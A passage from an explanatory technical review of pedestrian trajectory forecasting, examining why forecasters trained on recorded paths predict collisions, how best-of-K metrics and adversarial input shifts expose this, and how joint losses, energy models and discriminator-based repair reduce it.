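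Scoring each person separately strengthens this incentive because, with 20 futures for each of $N$ people, ordinary ADE can be computed from the best of $20^N$ combinations. Weng and colleagues noticed one consequence in AgentFormer, which often predicted that a person standing still would set off at normal speed. Only 1,887 of the 34,161 pedestrians in the data, or 5.5%, did so. These unlikely departures don't worsen ADE as long as another sample keeps the person standing, but in a crowd each of them may pass through somebody else.

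Spreading out the predicted paths doesn't have to cause collisions. When two people are walking straight at each other, their predicted paths collide less often if they are spread out, which may be why the uniform predictor has fewer collisions than the constant-velocity model. For people who walk side by side, or who would have passed with room to spare, spreading the paths creates overlaps. A forecaster could avoid these by coordinating the paths within each scene, but this wouldn't improve its best-of-20 ADE.

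Researchers also design forecasters to score well on benchmarks. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) notes that models built for distance-based benchmarks often predict exactly as many paths as the benchmark counts, and train only the predicted path closest to the true one. It argues that different metrics reward conflicting behaviours, so a model specialised for one metric does worse on others.

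### Small errors in the observed paths

The collision rates so far were calculated on the assumption that everyone's observed positions are correct. In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when one person's observed positions are slightly wrong. They used an *adversarial attack*, a search for the small change in the input that worsens the output most.

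The attack starts from the real observations and calculates how the predicted distances between this person and the neighbours would change if each observed position moved slightly. It then shifts the positions in the direction that brings two predicted paths together, and repeats this up to 100 times or until the forecaster predicts a collision. The search also determines which neighbour to target and at which future step. No position may move more than 0.2 m, and two people count as colliding when their centres come within 0.2 m of each other.

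| Forecaster | Collision rate before | Collision rate after | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| Social Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
| Social GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| Directional Pooling | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

The last two forecasters ran on different data from the first four, so the table does not rank the forecasters. For each one, though, shifts of a few centimetres produced a predicted collision in most cases.

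These are worst cases, as no tracking system makes errors designed to cause collisions. A more realistic control experiment added random errors averaging 0.2 m to every position, which raised the collision rate of Directional Pooling from 7.3% to 17.6%. Saadatnejad and colleagues cite localisation systems with average errors above 0.2 m, so noise of that size is plausible. But the test is harsh if the errors in successive frames are independent. With frames 0.4 seconds apart, such errors change a person's apparent speed by roughly 0.7 m/s, about half a normal walking pace, and the study found that predictions depend heavily on the last observed positions. A real tracker would smooth out some of this. Smoothing also weakened the deliberate attack on Directional Pooling, but the collision rate was still 61.6%.

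These networks have learned something about avoidance. Another test computed the attack's shifts with the neighbours' predicted paths held fixed. In the paper's example, this attack failed because the forecaster changed those paths in response. Saadatnejad and colleagues conclude that the networks have a limited social understanding, which lets them react to some changes but not avoid collisions reliably.

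The hand-written Social Force model was much more robust. It had no collisions on the original observations and a collision rate of at most 1.3% on shifted observations that the attack had prepared for the neural networks. Shifts prepared for one network produced collision rates between 41% and 88% when the researchers tried them on another. The researchers never ran the attack on the Social Force model itself, so its worst-case rate may be higher. Even so, the comparison favours a model with an explicit avoidance rule over several networks that predict recorded paths more accurately.

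### Forecasters from 2021 to 2025

Best-of-20 accuracy has improved only a little since AgentFormer. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Lee, Bae and Jeon, 2026) lists an ADE on ETH/UCY of 0.23 m for AgentFormer and 0.20 m for MoFlow, which was published in 2025. Few papers report collisions and infeasible paths alongside these errors. Liu and colleagues (2026) did so when they re-evaluated four forecasters published between 2021 and 2024, using the original trained models. The table averages each forecaster's results over the five ETH/UCY scenes. Its fourth column gives the mean error of all 20 samples.

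| Forecaster | Best-of-20 ADE | Joint ADE | ADE of all 20 | Collision rate | Infeasible paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer (2021) | 0.23 m | 0.44 m | 1.07 m | 7.6% | 12.2% |
| GP-Graph (2022) | 0.23 m | 0.44 m | 0.82 m | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| EqMotion (2023) | 0.24 m | 0.39 m | 1.17 m | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| SingularTrajectory (2024) | 0.21 m | 0.43 m | 1.08 m | 11.1% | 5.9% |
| Recorded paths | | | | 0.9% | 0.5% |

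EqMotion's averages need correcting because of the sparse ETH scene, where 52% of its predicted pedestrians collide and 68% of its paths are infeasible, far more than in any other scene. Something probably went wrong in that run, because its ADE there is 0.50 m, while Lee and colleagues report 0.40 m. Over the other four scenes, its collision rate is 13% and its infeasible rate is 9%.

SingularTrajectory is the newest of the four and the most accurate by best-of-20 ADE, but its predicted people collide more often than those of AgentFormer or GP-Graph. However, it has the fewest infeasible paths and is the only one of the four that uses a map. Joint ADE is no better a guide to collisions. EqMotion has the lowest joint ADE and the highest collision rate, with or without the ETH scene. JACoP, the researchers' own forecaster, which rules out colliding combinations of paths, has the highest best-of-20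 ADE in the comparison at 0.30 m and the lowest collision rate at 0.2%.

In the crowded UNIV scene, the four older forecasters have collision rates between 17.9% and 23.0%, compared with 3.5% in the recordings. AgentFormer's rate is 20.5%, close to the 20.4% that Weng and colleagues found three years earlier. The two teams prepared their data and checked for collisions differently, so this agreement makes it unlikely that a mistake in one team's code caused the gap between the forecasts and the recordings.

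A separate study found the same problem with walls and other obstacles. In *ECAM*, Rosin, Rahman and Vascon (2025) trained three recent forecasters as baselines for an obstacle-avoidance method and averaged five runs of each. All three received a map as input, and their best-of-20 ADEs were nearly equal, between 0.22 and 0.23 m. However, their shares of infeasible paths were 8.4%, 12.1% and 14.1%, so the worst forecaster produced two thirds more infeasible paths than the best, a difference not visible in the ADEs. In the ETH scene, the worst of them sent almost a quarter of its paths into obstacles.

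A smaller comparison by Liu and colleagues includes three other recent models. It uses the Stanford Drone Dataset and a collision threshold of five pixels, or roughly 0.2 m.

| Forecaster | Best-of-20 ADE | Collision rate | Infeasible paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART (2024) | 7.42 pixels | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| MGF (2024) | 7.71 pixels | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| NMRF (2025) | 7.86 pixels | 0.4% | 6.6% |

NMRF is the least accurate of the three and has the fewest collisions, but also the most infeasible paths. A forecaster that predicts few collisions between people may still predict paths that run into walls. The collision rates are low partly because the scenes contain so few people, and they are weak evidence of how these models would perform in a crowd.

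The size of the gap also depends on the test. Lee and colleagues report collision rates of 2.2% to 3.0% on ETH/UCY for five forecasters, including GP-Graph and SingularTrajectory. Liu and colleagues found 6.8% for GP-Graph and 11.1% for SingularTrajectory. Lee and colleagues used a different evaluation protocol, and they note that the diversity of the samples affects the result.

One measure of accuracy, the average error of all 20 samples, gives the same ranking as collision rate in the re-evaluation by Liu and colleagues. From best to worst on both, the order is JACoP, GP-Graph, AgentFormer, SingularTrajectory and EqMotion. The two rankings still match without the suspicious ETH scene. This makes sense because a forecaster scores well only if all its samples stay near the recorded path, and recorded paths rarely collide. But the comparison covers only five models, and the rankings sometimes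 differ within single scenes. In ZARA1, EqMotion has a lower average error than SingularTrajectory but more than twice as many collisions. Average error also penalises legitimate variety, so a forecaster could do well on it in most cases by sending all 20 samples straight ahead.

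## Why does a loss on recorded paths miss collisions between generated paths?

A collision is a relation between two generated paths, so it affects a loss on recorded paths only indirectly. Van der Heiden and colleagues built SafeCritic on this observation. They argue that a forecaster's generated paths cannot be known in advance because it produces them during training. A dataset can supply the position of a wall or a neighbour's recorded path, but not the neighbours' generated paths, which the forecaster must also avoid. They conclude that standard supervised learning is "not straightforward" here.

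That is a weaker claim than "impossible", and SafeCritic still uses a supervised loss on the distance between the recorded path and the closest sample, alongside its safety term. The question is therefore how much a forecaster can learn about collisions from a loss on recorded paths, and what limits that learning.

### Two people in a corridor

Suppose Ana and Ben walk towards each other along the middle of a corridor. They always step to opposite sides, each 0.4 m from the centre line, so their centres are 0.8 m apart when they pass and no recorded pair of paths collides. In half of the recordings Ana takes the north side and Ben the south, and in the other half the sides are reversed.

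Let $a$ and $b$ be their sideways positions in metres, with north positive. A forecaster that predicts a single future has the expected squared error

$$\tfrac12\big[(a-0.4)^2+(b+0.4)^2\big]+\tfrac12\big[(a+0.4)^2+(b-0.4)^2\big]=a^2+b^2+0.32 .$$

The expected squared error is smallest at $a=b=0$, where both people walk straight into each other. Predicting either arrangement that people really use gives 0.64, twice the minimum. With plain distance instead of squared distance, every position from one side to the other has the same expected error of 0.4 m per person.

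Multi-modal forecasting removes the averaging but can still generate collisions. A marginal forecaster, which draws each path independently, puts Ana and Ben on the same side in half of its scenes even when its probabilities are correct. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that marginal prediction can produce such collisions, but that it remains more popular than joint prediction in competitions because it requires less computation and is easier to evaluate.

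The usual scores barely reflect the problem. Each generated scene has a one in four chance of matching the recorded arrangement, so the chance that none of 20 scenes matches is $(3/4)^{20}$, or about 0.3%. Ordinary ADE is even less sensitive, because it needs only one sample with Ana on the correct side and one with Ben on the correct side. For each pedestrian, the chance that no sample is on the correct side is about one in a million. The table gives expected errors, counting only the sideways distance and treating it as constant over the forecast.

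| Forecaster | Scenes with a collision | Best-of-20 error | Joint best-of-20 error | Joint best-of-3 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always straight ahead | 100% | 0.4 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Perfect separate predictions | 50% | almost 0 | 0.001 m | 0.175 m |
| Perfect joint predictions | 0% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.1 m |

With 20 samples, a forecaster that predicts collisions in half its scenes has a joint error about a millimetre higher than a perfect forecaster's. With three samples, the difference is 7.5 cm. Joint error is more sensitive in a crowd. If five such pairs meet in the same scene, 20 samples miss the recorded arrangement 98% of the time with separate predictions and 53% of the time with joint ones.

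### The recording shows only one of the futures

Suppose the recording has Ana on the north side and Ben on the south, and the forecaster generates the reverse. This is a good forecast, since people pass that way half of the time, but its displacement error is 0.8 m per person. If both paths move halfway towards the recording, Ana and Ben collide head-on, yet the error falls to 0.4 m, so the collision scores better than the safe forecast.

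Now suppose the forecaster generates southward paths for both of them. Ben's generated path is identical to his recorded path, so its error is zero, even though it collides with Ana's. The recording shows only what Ben did when Ana was on the other side, not what he would have done with her in his way.

This is the strongest part of SafeCritic's argument, but van der Heiden and colleagues go too far when they describe the absence of a clear learning objective. A collision between two generated paths can be recognised without a recorded counterpart, because the distance between the paths is easy to compute. Avoiding such collisions is therefore a clear enough objective, although a loss on recorded paths doesn't include it.

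### Almost no recorded collisions

The recordings also contain very few collisions for a forecaster to learn from. Weng and colleagues report collision rates in the recorded paths that round to zero for ETH and ZARA1, and are 0.1% for HOTEL, 0.2% for ZARA2 and 2.1% for the crowded UNIV scene. *Social NCE* argues that a network can hardly learn what a collision is if all its training data come from people who behaved safely.

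The scarcity of recorded collisions matters when a network learns to classify paths as colliding or safe, because it needs examples of both. If only five people in a thousand collide, the network can be right 99.5% of the time by always predicting "safe". Van der Heiden and colleagues describe this scarcity as an obstacle to a supervised collision loss. Generated paths provide more examples of collisions. On the UCY scenes, they counted about five times as many collisions in Social GAN's predictions as in the recordings, and SafeCritic trains its critic on the generator's own output.

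A forecaster that learns probabilities, however, can use the absence of collisions as evidence. If a thousand pairs pass and none collide, a high predicted collision rate fits the data badly. But this evidence is weak in small datasets. After $n$ encounters without a collision, a true rate of up to about $3/n$ is compatible with the data at the 95% level, so 100 collision-free head-on encounters cannot rule out a collision rate of about 3%. Real encounters also differ in speed, angle and crowding, which leaves few recordings of any one kind.

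Many recorded pedestrians stand still or walk straight ahead with nobody in their way, so their paths show no avoidance. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* tested leaving these paths out of the loss by training the same network either on everyone's path or only on that of the primary pedestrian, who is usually interacting with somebody. On real data, training only on the primary pedestrian lowered the collision rate from 7.4% to 5.4% and the ADE from 0.59 m to 0.56 m. On simulated crowds, it lowered the collision rate from 11.9% to 2.2%. Neither version had a collision term, so a network can learn some avoidance from recorded paths, and how much it learns depends on which paths the loss includes.

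### Uncorrected samples

The best-of-K loss discards much of that information. If a forecaster always outputs the same 20 scenes for the corridor, its joint best-of-20 loss is zero when one scene shows Ana north and Ben south and another shows the reverse. The other 18 scenes can all be collisions without changing the loss, so the loss provides no training signal to change them. The ordinary per-person loss can be zero even if all 20 scenes are collisions. For example, ten scenes with both people on the north side and ten with both on the south contain a correct path for each person, whichever arrangement occurs.

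Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) give an example of uncorrected samples in road traffic in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*. One of their forecasters generated six futures for a scene in which one vehicle has to yield to another. Both vehicles suddenly drove backwards in one future and stopped abruptly in another, and none of the six included the left turn that one of the vehicles actually made. The researchers attribute these failures to the best-of-K loss. This is a single illustrative scene, so it doesn't show how common such futures are.

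Kothari and Alahi ran a similar check with pedestrians, using Forking Paths, a dataset with several true futures for the same past. They chose a scene with four main routes and trained a forecaster with a best-of-four loss. It spread its paths almost uniformly instead of concentrating them on the four routes.

However, "uncorrected" describes a single training step. When a forecaster draws its samples at random, a sample from any region may come closest to the recorded path at the next step, so over many steps training shapes the whole distribution. The result is the flattened distribution that Thiede and Brahma derived. Suppose Ana and Ben ended up on the same side in one encounter out of 100. Under the square-root rule, they would do so in about one generated scene out of 11, and under the milder two-thirds power, in about one out of 22. Thiede and Brahma also argue that the distortion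 grows with the number of samples, K.

### Recorded neighbours in training, generated neighbours in use

Some forecasters are also trained under easier conditions than those they are used in. Kothari and Alahi train SGANv2 to predict one person per scene, given the neighbours' recorded futures. At test time, it has to predict everyone at once, using only its own predictions for the neighbours.

In the corridor, Ben's recorded path soon starts to bend south during training, and Ana's goes north. The network can fit every recording by learning a simple rule of moving each person to the side the other is leaving free. At test time, both paths are generated, and both may begin with a step to the north. The rule then sends both south, then both north again, so they keep blocking each other. Real people sort this out after a step or two, but no recording in the example shows it, so the network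 isn't trained to do it.

*Social NCE* describes a general problem in which prediction errors accumulate and the forecaster drifts into situations that differ from its training data. Jing and colleagues made the same point in 2026. But there is little evidence that recorded neighbours in particular cause many collisions. The primary-pedestrian training that lowered collisions in *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* also used recorded neighbours, so any harm they did in that test was smaller than the benefit of concentrating on people who interact.

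### The collision count has no useful gradient

If the loss doesn't contain collisions, the obvious remedy is to count them and minimise the count. The difficulty is that neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each output moved slightly and then adjusts the network accordingly. With a threshold of 0.2 m, the collision count when Ana and Ben pass is

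$$C=\mathbf 1\big[\,|a-b|<0.2\,\big],\qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial a}=\frac{\partial C}{\partial b}=0\quad\text{wherever } |a-b|\neq 0.2 .$$

If two generated paths pass 0.10 m apart, the collision count is 1. If each path moves a centimetre outwards, they pass 0.12 m apart and the count is still 1. The gradient is zero here, so training on the count would not move the paths further apart. The count changes only at 0.2 m, where it jumps and has no derivative.

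Although the raw collision count has a flat gradient, a forecaster can still be trained to avoid collisions. One option is to use the probability of a collision, which does have a gradient. If the forecaster puts Ana and Ben on the same side in 50% of its scenes, training can lower that share gradually. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates this gradient by sampling scenes and making the ones with good scores more likely. Van der Heiden and colleagues decided against it because its estimates vary too much from one set of samples to the next, and trained a critic instead. Another option is to replace the count with a smooth penalty that grows as two people get closer.

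### What unlimited data would achieve

Despite these difficulties, recorded paths may still be sufficient in principle. The most favourable case for testing this is a forecaster that assigns a probability to each complete scene and trains by *maximum likelihood*, which means adjusting the forecaster to make the recorded scenes as probable as possible.

Suppose it gives a total probability $\varepsilon$ to scenes in which Ana and Ben choose the same side, and divides the rest equally between the two real arrangements. Every recorded scene then has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2$, and the loss is

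$$-\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}=\ln 2-\ln(1-\varepsilon),$$

which is lowest at $\varepsilon=0$. The forecaster learns never to predict a collision, although the loss has no collision term and the data contain no collisions. Probabilities must add up to one, so any probability spent on collisions is missing from the scenes that really happen.

This holds beyond the corridor. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that most training methods for generative models recover the true distribution if the model can represent it and the data are unlimited. Under those conditions, a joint forecaster would reproduce the human collision rate, along with any tracking errors that look like collisions. A forecaster can therefore, in principle, learn collision avoidance from a loss on recorded paths.

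Both conditions matter, however. Suppose the forecaster can only represent Ana's and Ben's sideways positions as a joint Gaussian. Even with unlimited data, the best fit is centred on the middle of the corridor. The difference $a-b$ then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.8 m, so the two pass within 0.2 m of each other in 20% of the generated scenes. With a separate Gaussian for each person, as in Social LSTM's output, they pass that close in 28%. Theis and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted one Gaussian to data from a mixture of several. The maximum-likelihood fit gave no data point a very low probability, but it put a lot of probability where there were no data.

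Modern generative models are much more flexible than a Gaussian, but they can still generate paths that collide. Konstantinidis and colleagues also trained a CVAE, which learns a distribution over whole scenes instead of correcting the best of six predictions. On a large driving dataset, its best version had a joint displacement error 13.7% lower than a marginal baseline's, but its collision rate was 1.5%, compared with the baseline's 0.9%. They suggest that the model's wide distribution covers more possible futures but also produces more unrealistic combinations. When they constrained the distribution more tightly, the collision rate fell to 1.1%. These rates count collisions only in the predicted future closest to the recording, not in the other five.

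### How little a few collisions cost

Even when maximum likelihood favours the right answer, it may do so only slightly. Take any forecaster with density $p(Y)$ that never predicts a collision, and move a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability onto collisions that never occur in the data. If $q(Y)$ is the true density, the expected loss becomes

$$-\int q(Y)\ln\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p(Y)\big]\,dY=-\int q(Y)\ln p(Y)\,dY-\ln(1-\varepsilon).$$

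The likelihood penalty for collisions is $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, however severe they are. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, it is $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05 nats (the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms). In the corridor example, where predictions are perfect for each pedestrian separately but produce collisions in half of all scenes, the penalty is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Likelihood therefore reveals a failure that best-of-20 errors miss, but eliminating collisions from the last few per cent of scenes barely reduces the loss.

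A forecast for Ana and Ben consists of 48 numbers, two coordinates for each of two people at 12 steps. If the errors in these numbers are independent and Gaussian, reducing their standard deviation by 0.1%, from 30 cm to 29.97 cm, lowers the loss as much as removing the 5% of collisions. An ideal training process would achieve both, but a real network has limited capacity and training time, so a slight improvement in everyone's predicted positions can outweigh a clear improvement in safety.

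Theis and colleagues give a more extreme version of the argument. If a model draws 99% of its samples from a useless distribution and 1% from an excellent one, its log-likelihood is at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, below that of the excellent model. Different models of small images can be thousands of nats apart, so a drop of 4.6 nats is hardly noticeable. Paths have far fewer dimensions than images, so the drop is relatively larger for a forecaster, but the same reasoning applies.

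The evidence does add up over many recordings. Across 100 encounters just like Ana and Ben's, generating collisions 5% of the time adds 5.1 nats to the total loss, which corresponds to odds of about 170 to 1 in favour of a forecaster that generates none. That would be convincing if the encounters really were alike and the two forecasters differed only in their collisions.

One way to increase the penalty for collisions is to score the generated scenes as well. *Generative Hybrid Representations for Activity Forecasting with No-Regret Learning* (2019) adds a second term to the likelihood, which penalises samples that are improbable under an approximation $\tilde p$ of the data distribution. If $\tilde p$ is a thousand times lower for collisions than for ordinary scenes, moving 5% of the samples onto collisions adds $0.05\ln 1000$, or 0.35 nats, about seven times the penalty under likelihood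 alone. This works only if $\tilde p$ is low for collisions. An approximation built from Ana's and Ben's separate probabilities would give the same probability to two people on the same side as to two on opposite sides, so the extra term would not increase the penalty.

### Displacement error as a stand-in

The claim holds only in practice. With the datasets, models and losses in common use, training on recorded paths does not reliably remove excess collisions, so "not straightforward" was about right. Such training gives the forecaster little, and sometimes no, information about these collisions.

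People who use forecasts want predicted paths that are likely and could all happen together. Displacement error is a reasonable stand-in for this up to a point, because the recorded people avoided each other, and generated paths that stay close enough to the recorded ones do too. If two people were $D$ apart at some moment and a collision means coming within $r$, their generated positions can collide only if the two errors add up to more than $D-r$, so keeping each person's error below $(D-r)/2$ rules out a collision. For Ana and Ben, with $D=0.8$ m and $r=0.2$ m, that limit is 0.3 m.

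The four older forecasters that Liu and colleagues re-evaluated have best-of-20 errors just inside this limit, but their errors averaged over all 20 samples are about three to four times the limit. Displacement error is thus a fair stand-in for safety when every sample is accurate, but a best-of-K score measures only the most accurate sample. Even research on joint prediction relies mainly on such scores, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026).

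## Can collisions be reduced without a safety objective?

A forecaster learns something about avoidance from recorded paths, so using those paths better might prevent predicted collisions without adding a collision term to training. Some methods train the forecaster on whole scenes or make it model how people respond to each other. Others leave training unchanged and correct the finished forecast by moving paths that collide or choosing compatible paths. Both approaches can reduce collisions, but in crowds of real pedestrians, the only one of these methods that brings them close to zero uses an explicit collision check.

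### Training on whole scenes

Weng and colleagues suspected that forecasters such as AgentFormer already have an architecture that can model interactions, but train on the wrong loss. AgentFormer's best-of-K term picks the best path for each person separately. They added a joint version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}}=\min_{k}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert Y^{(k)}_n-Y^{*}_n\rVert^2 .$$

Like joint ADE, the loss term sums the errors of everyone in each generated scene before taking the minimum across scenes. Each training step finds the generated scene closest to the recording and moves everyone's predicted positions in it towards their recorded positions. The term includes no distance between people and no collision threshold, so it tests whether joint training alone can reduce collisions.

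The researchers added it to AgentFormer and to View Vertically, without changing either architecture. The table gives averages over the five ETH/UCY scenes, except for the last column.

| Forecaster | ADE | Joint ADE | Collision rate | Collision rate, UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 0.233 m | 0.384 m | 6.3% | 20.4% |
| AgentFormer with joint loss | 0.245 m | 0.357 m | 5.4% | 16.3% |
| View Vertically | 0.267 m | 0.408 m | 7.7% | 21.2% |
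| View Vertically with joint loss | 0.292 m | 0.392 m | 8.8% | 27.6% |
| Recorded paths | | | 0.5% | 2.1% |

AgentFormer's collision rate fell by about a seventh, and its ADE rose slightly. Nine tenths of the reduction in collisions came from UNIV. The collision rate is still more than ten times the recorded rate. The paper's other collision figure, which appears to be the rate in the best joint future, rose from 14.8% to 15.9%.

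View Vertically's collision rate in UNIV rose by 30% even though its joint ADE there improved by 20%, from 0.654 m to 0.523 m, the largest gain for either forecaster in that scene. Weng and colleagues conclude that optimising for joint accuracy naturally reduces collisions, but their results support this for only one of the two forecasters.

Even for AgentFormer, the benefit depends on which training stages use the joint term. AgentFormer first learns to generate paths and then, with most of its weights fixed, learns to draw a varied set of 20. Replacing the per-person term with the joint one only in the second stage left the collision rate at 6.4%. Using the joint term alone in both stages lowered it to 5.1%, the best result, but raised ADE to 0.293 m. The reduction was smallest, from 20.1% to 18.0%, among people who came near somebody walking in a different direction, which is where avoidance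 matters most.

These gains are probably small because the joint term, like the per-person term, corrects only one of the 20 scenes at each step.

### Modelling how people respond to each other

A forecaster can also learn more from the same recordings if its network models interactions more closely, as Kothari and Alahi designed SGANv2 to do. Many earlier GANs took in a person's neighbours only once, at the end of the observed past. SGANv2's generator and discriminator both take them in at every step, including the predicted ones. The discriminator couldn't detect a collision from one path at a time.

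Their tests on the real scenes of TrajNet++ separate the effects of the two changes. Without interaction modelling, the collision rate for the primary pedestrian was 9.6%. Adding it to the generator lowered the rate to 3.9%, and adding it to both the generator and the discriminator lowered it to 3.1%. The best-of-3 errors barely changed. Neither version has a collision term, so this is strong evidence that architecture affects the collision rate.

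On simulated crowds, the discriminator made a much larger difference. Kothari and Alahi trained several GANs without the best-of-K loss, so that the generator had to learn from the discriminator.

| Forecaster | What its discriminator sees | Collision rate | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN | No interactions | 24.9% | 8.9 m |
| Social-BiGAT | Interactions at the last step | 8.4% | 8.9 m |
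| SGANv2 with a recurrent discriminator | Interactions at every step | 0.8% | 8.8 m |
| SGANv2 with a transformer discriminator | Interactions at every step | 0.2% | 8.6 m |
| True simulated paths | | 0.0% | 8.6 m |

The last column measures how far people are from their eventual destination when the forecast ends. This matters because a model can avoid collisions by predicting that people stop walking. Kothari and Alahi report that the version with the recurrent discriminator did this, and its predicted people ended 0.2 m further from their goals than the real ones. The distance alone is weak evidence of stopping, since Social GAN's predicted people ended even further away but collided often. Still, a low collision rate means little unless the predicted people also make realistic progress.

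The near-zero result did not hold for real pedestrians. On ETH/UCY, SGANv2's collision rate before any correction averages 4.1%, compared with 4.2% for Social GAN in the same table. In UNIV, the rates are 11.5% and 11.8%. Simulated pedestrians all follow the same avoidance rule, and their trajectories have no tracking errors, which probably makes avoidance much easier to learn from them.

Another joint model produces few collisions on real data, though in sparse scenes. *Neuralized Markov Random Field for Interaction-Aware Stochastic Human Trajectory Prediction* (Fang, Hsu and Lee, 2025) describes NMRF, which divides the future into short segments and predicts each one from the one before. Before each new segment, it passes information between people who are close to each other, so each person's predicted path can respond to the others. Its losses contain only the error of the best sample,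 a term that regularises the random codes and a term that keeps the samples varied. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, NMRF had a collision rate of 0.4% on the Stanford Drone Dataset, the lowest of the three existing forecasters and slightly above the 0.2% of JACoP, which explicitly excludes collisions.

Researchers can also train a network to predict how paths cross, as Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues (2026) do with vehicle forecasters in *Future-Interactions-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Braid Theory*. For each pair of road users, they plot both positions along one user's direction of travel against time. If the two lines cross, the road users draw level at that moment, and a label records which side the other user is on. If the lines don't cross, the label is "no crossing". The forecaster learns to predict these labels alongside the paths, with the label loss applied only to the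 best joint future.

For Ana and Ben, the label would indicate on which side they pass each other, which separate predictions fail to coordinate. But the label would be the same whether their centres were 80 cm or 5 cm apart, so the method trains the model to predict the type of encounter and leaves the distance to the ordinary displacement loss.

The gains are consistent but small. On the interactive scenes of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of driving recordings, QCNet's joint FDE fell from 4.53 m to 4.32 m. The joint FDE of QCNeXt, a version that already predicts scenes jointly, fell from 3.99 m to 3.95 m. The share of correct crossing labels in QCNet's most likely future rose from 86% to 87%. The paper reports joint accuracy but no collision rate, and View Vertically shows that joint accuracy can improve while collisions increase.

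### Learning which paths fit together

The strongest case for relying on recorded data comes from driving. Luo, Park and colleagues (2022), in *JFP*, start with a forecaster that gives each road user several candidate paths with probabilities. A second network then looks at pairs of candidates and assigns each pair an *energy*, a number that is high when the two paths don't fit together. A complete scene $s$, with one path $s_i$ for each road user, has the probability

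$$p(s)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i \ln q(s_i)-\sum_{(i,j)}E(s_i,s_j)\Big),$$

where $q(s_i)$ is the path's original probability and $E(s_i,s_j)$ the energy of a pair. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of all combinations add up to one.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a northern and a southern candidate with equal probability. If opposite sides have zero energy and the same side has energy $E$, the model puts them on the same side with probability

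$$\frac{e^{-E}}{1+e^{-E}} .$$

This is 50% for $E=0$, 12% for $E=2$ and 0.7% for $E=5$. The network learns to raise $E$ without collision labels, because training maximises the probability of the combinations in the recordings, where Ana and Ben never choose the same side. Unlike a best-of-K loss, this gives a training signal for every combination of candidates, through $Z$.

Luo and colleagues measured how often the most likely predicted paths of the two scored road users overlapped in Waymo's interactive scenes. The rate fell from 6.4% to 3.0% when they added the pairwise energies to the forecaster MultiPath++, and from 6.1% to 1.7% when they added them to Wayformer, a newer forecaster. Joint ADE improved in both cases. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model can learn to avoid overlaps without being given any knowledge of them.

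In full scenes with up to 40 road users, the improvement was smaller, from 0.99 to 0.79 overlapping pairs per scene. More data also didn't remove the need for joint modelling. On an internal dataset about 1,000 times larger, adding the energies still reduced overlaps involving the self-driving car from 0.03 to 0.01 per scene. All these counts cover only the most likely future, but collisions often occur in the others.

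*Diverse Yet Consistent* applies a similar idea to pedestrians. In it, Chu and Zhao (2026) present CODA, a diffusion model whose distribution over paths is multiplied by a learned energy term:

$$P_{\text{joint}}(Y)\propto P_{\text{diffusion}}(Y)\,e^{-E(Y)} .$$

The diffusion model generates each person's path, and the energy measures how well the paths fit together. Unlike JFP's loss, the loss printed in the paper only minimises the energies, without the normalising constant. A network could minimise this loss by giving low energy to every scene, including those with collisions, so the working method presumably depends on something the formula omits.

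CODA has an ADE of 0.17 m on ETH/UCY, the lowest of the methods Chu and Zhao compare. Its joint ADE is 0.40 m, better than MoFlow's 0.48 m but worse than the 0.36 m of AgentFormer with the joint loss. On basketball recordings, adding the energy term to the rest of the model reduced joint ADE by 5%, from 1.76 to 1.67. Chu and Zhao state that CODA has the lowest mean collision rate in their comparison, but that every method could still reduce its rate substantially.

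### Moving the paths that collide

A GAN normally discards its discriminator after training. Kothari and Alahi keep SGANv2's and use it to repair forecasts. When the primary pedestrian collides with someone in a generated future, they adjust that person's path $\hat Y$ in small steps:

$$\hat Y^{m+1}=\hat Y^{m}-\lambda\,\nabla_{\hat Y}\,\tfrac12\big(D(X,\hat Y^{m})-1\big)^2,\qquad \lambda=0.01 .$$

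Here $X$ is the observed past and $D$ is the score from the discriminator, which is trained to give real paths scores close to 1. Each step therefore moves the path in a direction that the discriminator scores as more realistic. The process takes up to five steps and doesn't change the weights of either network.

| Test data | Collision rate before | Collision rate after |
|---|---|---|
| TrajNet++, simulated | 1.9% | 0.6% |
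| TrajNet++, real | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| ETH/UCY, average | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| ETH/UCY, UNIV | 11.5% | 8.3% |

This step reduces collisions by about 70% on simulated data and 30% on real data, and the best-of-3 errors stay the same to the nearest ten centimetres. On ETH/UCY, nearly all of SGANv2's advantage over Social GAN comes from it rather than from the new architecture.

The discriminator learned from recorded paths, but a collision check selects which forecasts to repair. The measured collision rate can't rise, because the method leaves every collision-free sample alone. Even random nudges would probably separate some of the colliding pairs. The drop therefore reflects both what the discriminator has learned and the use of a collision check to select samples, and the published rates don't show how much each contributes.

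The method is also harder to apply in dense crowds. Moving one person away from a collision is simple if everyone else's path stays fixed, but when many people need correcting, each repair can cause a collision with someone else. The collision rate for the primary pedestrian doesn't measure this.

### Choosing paths that don't collide

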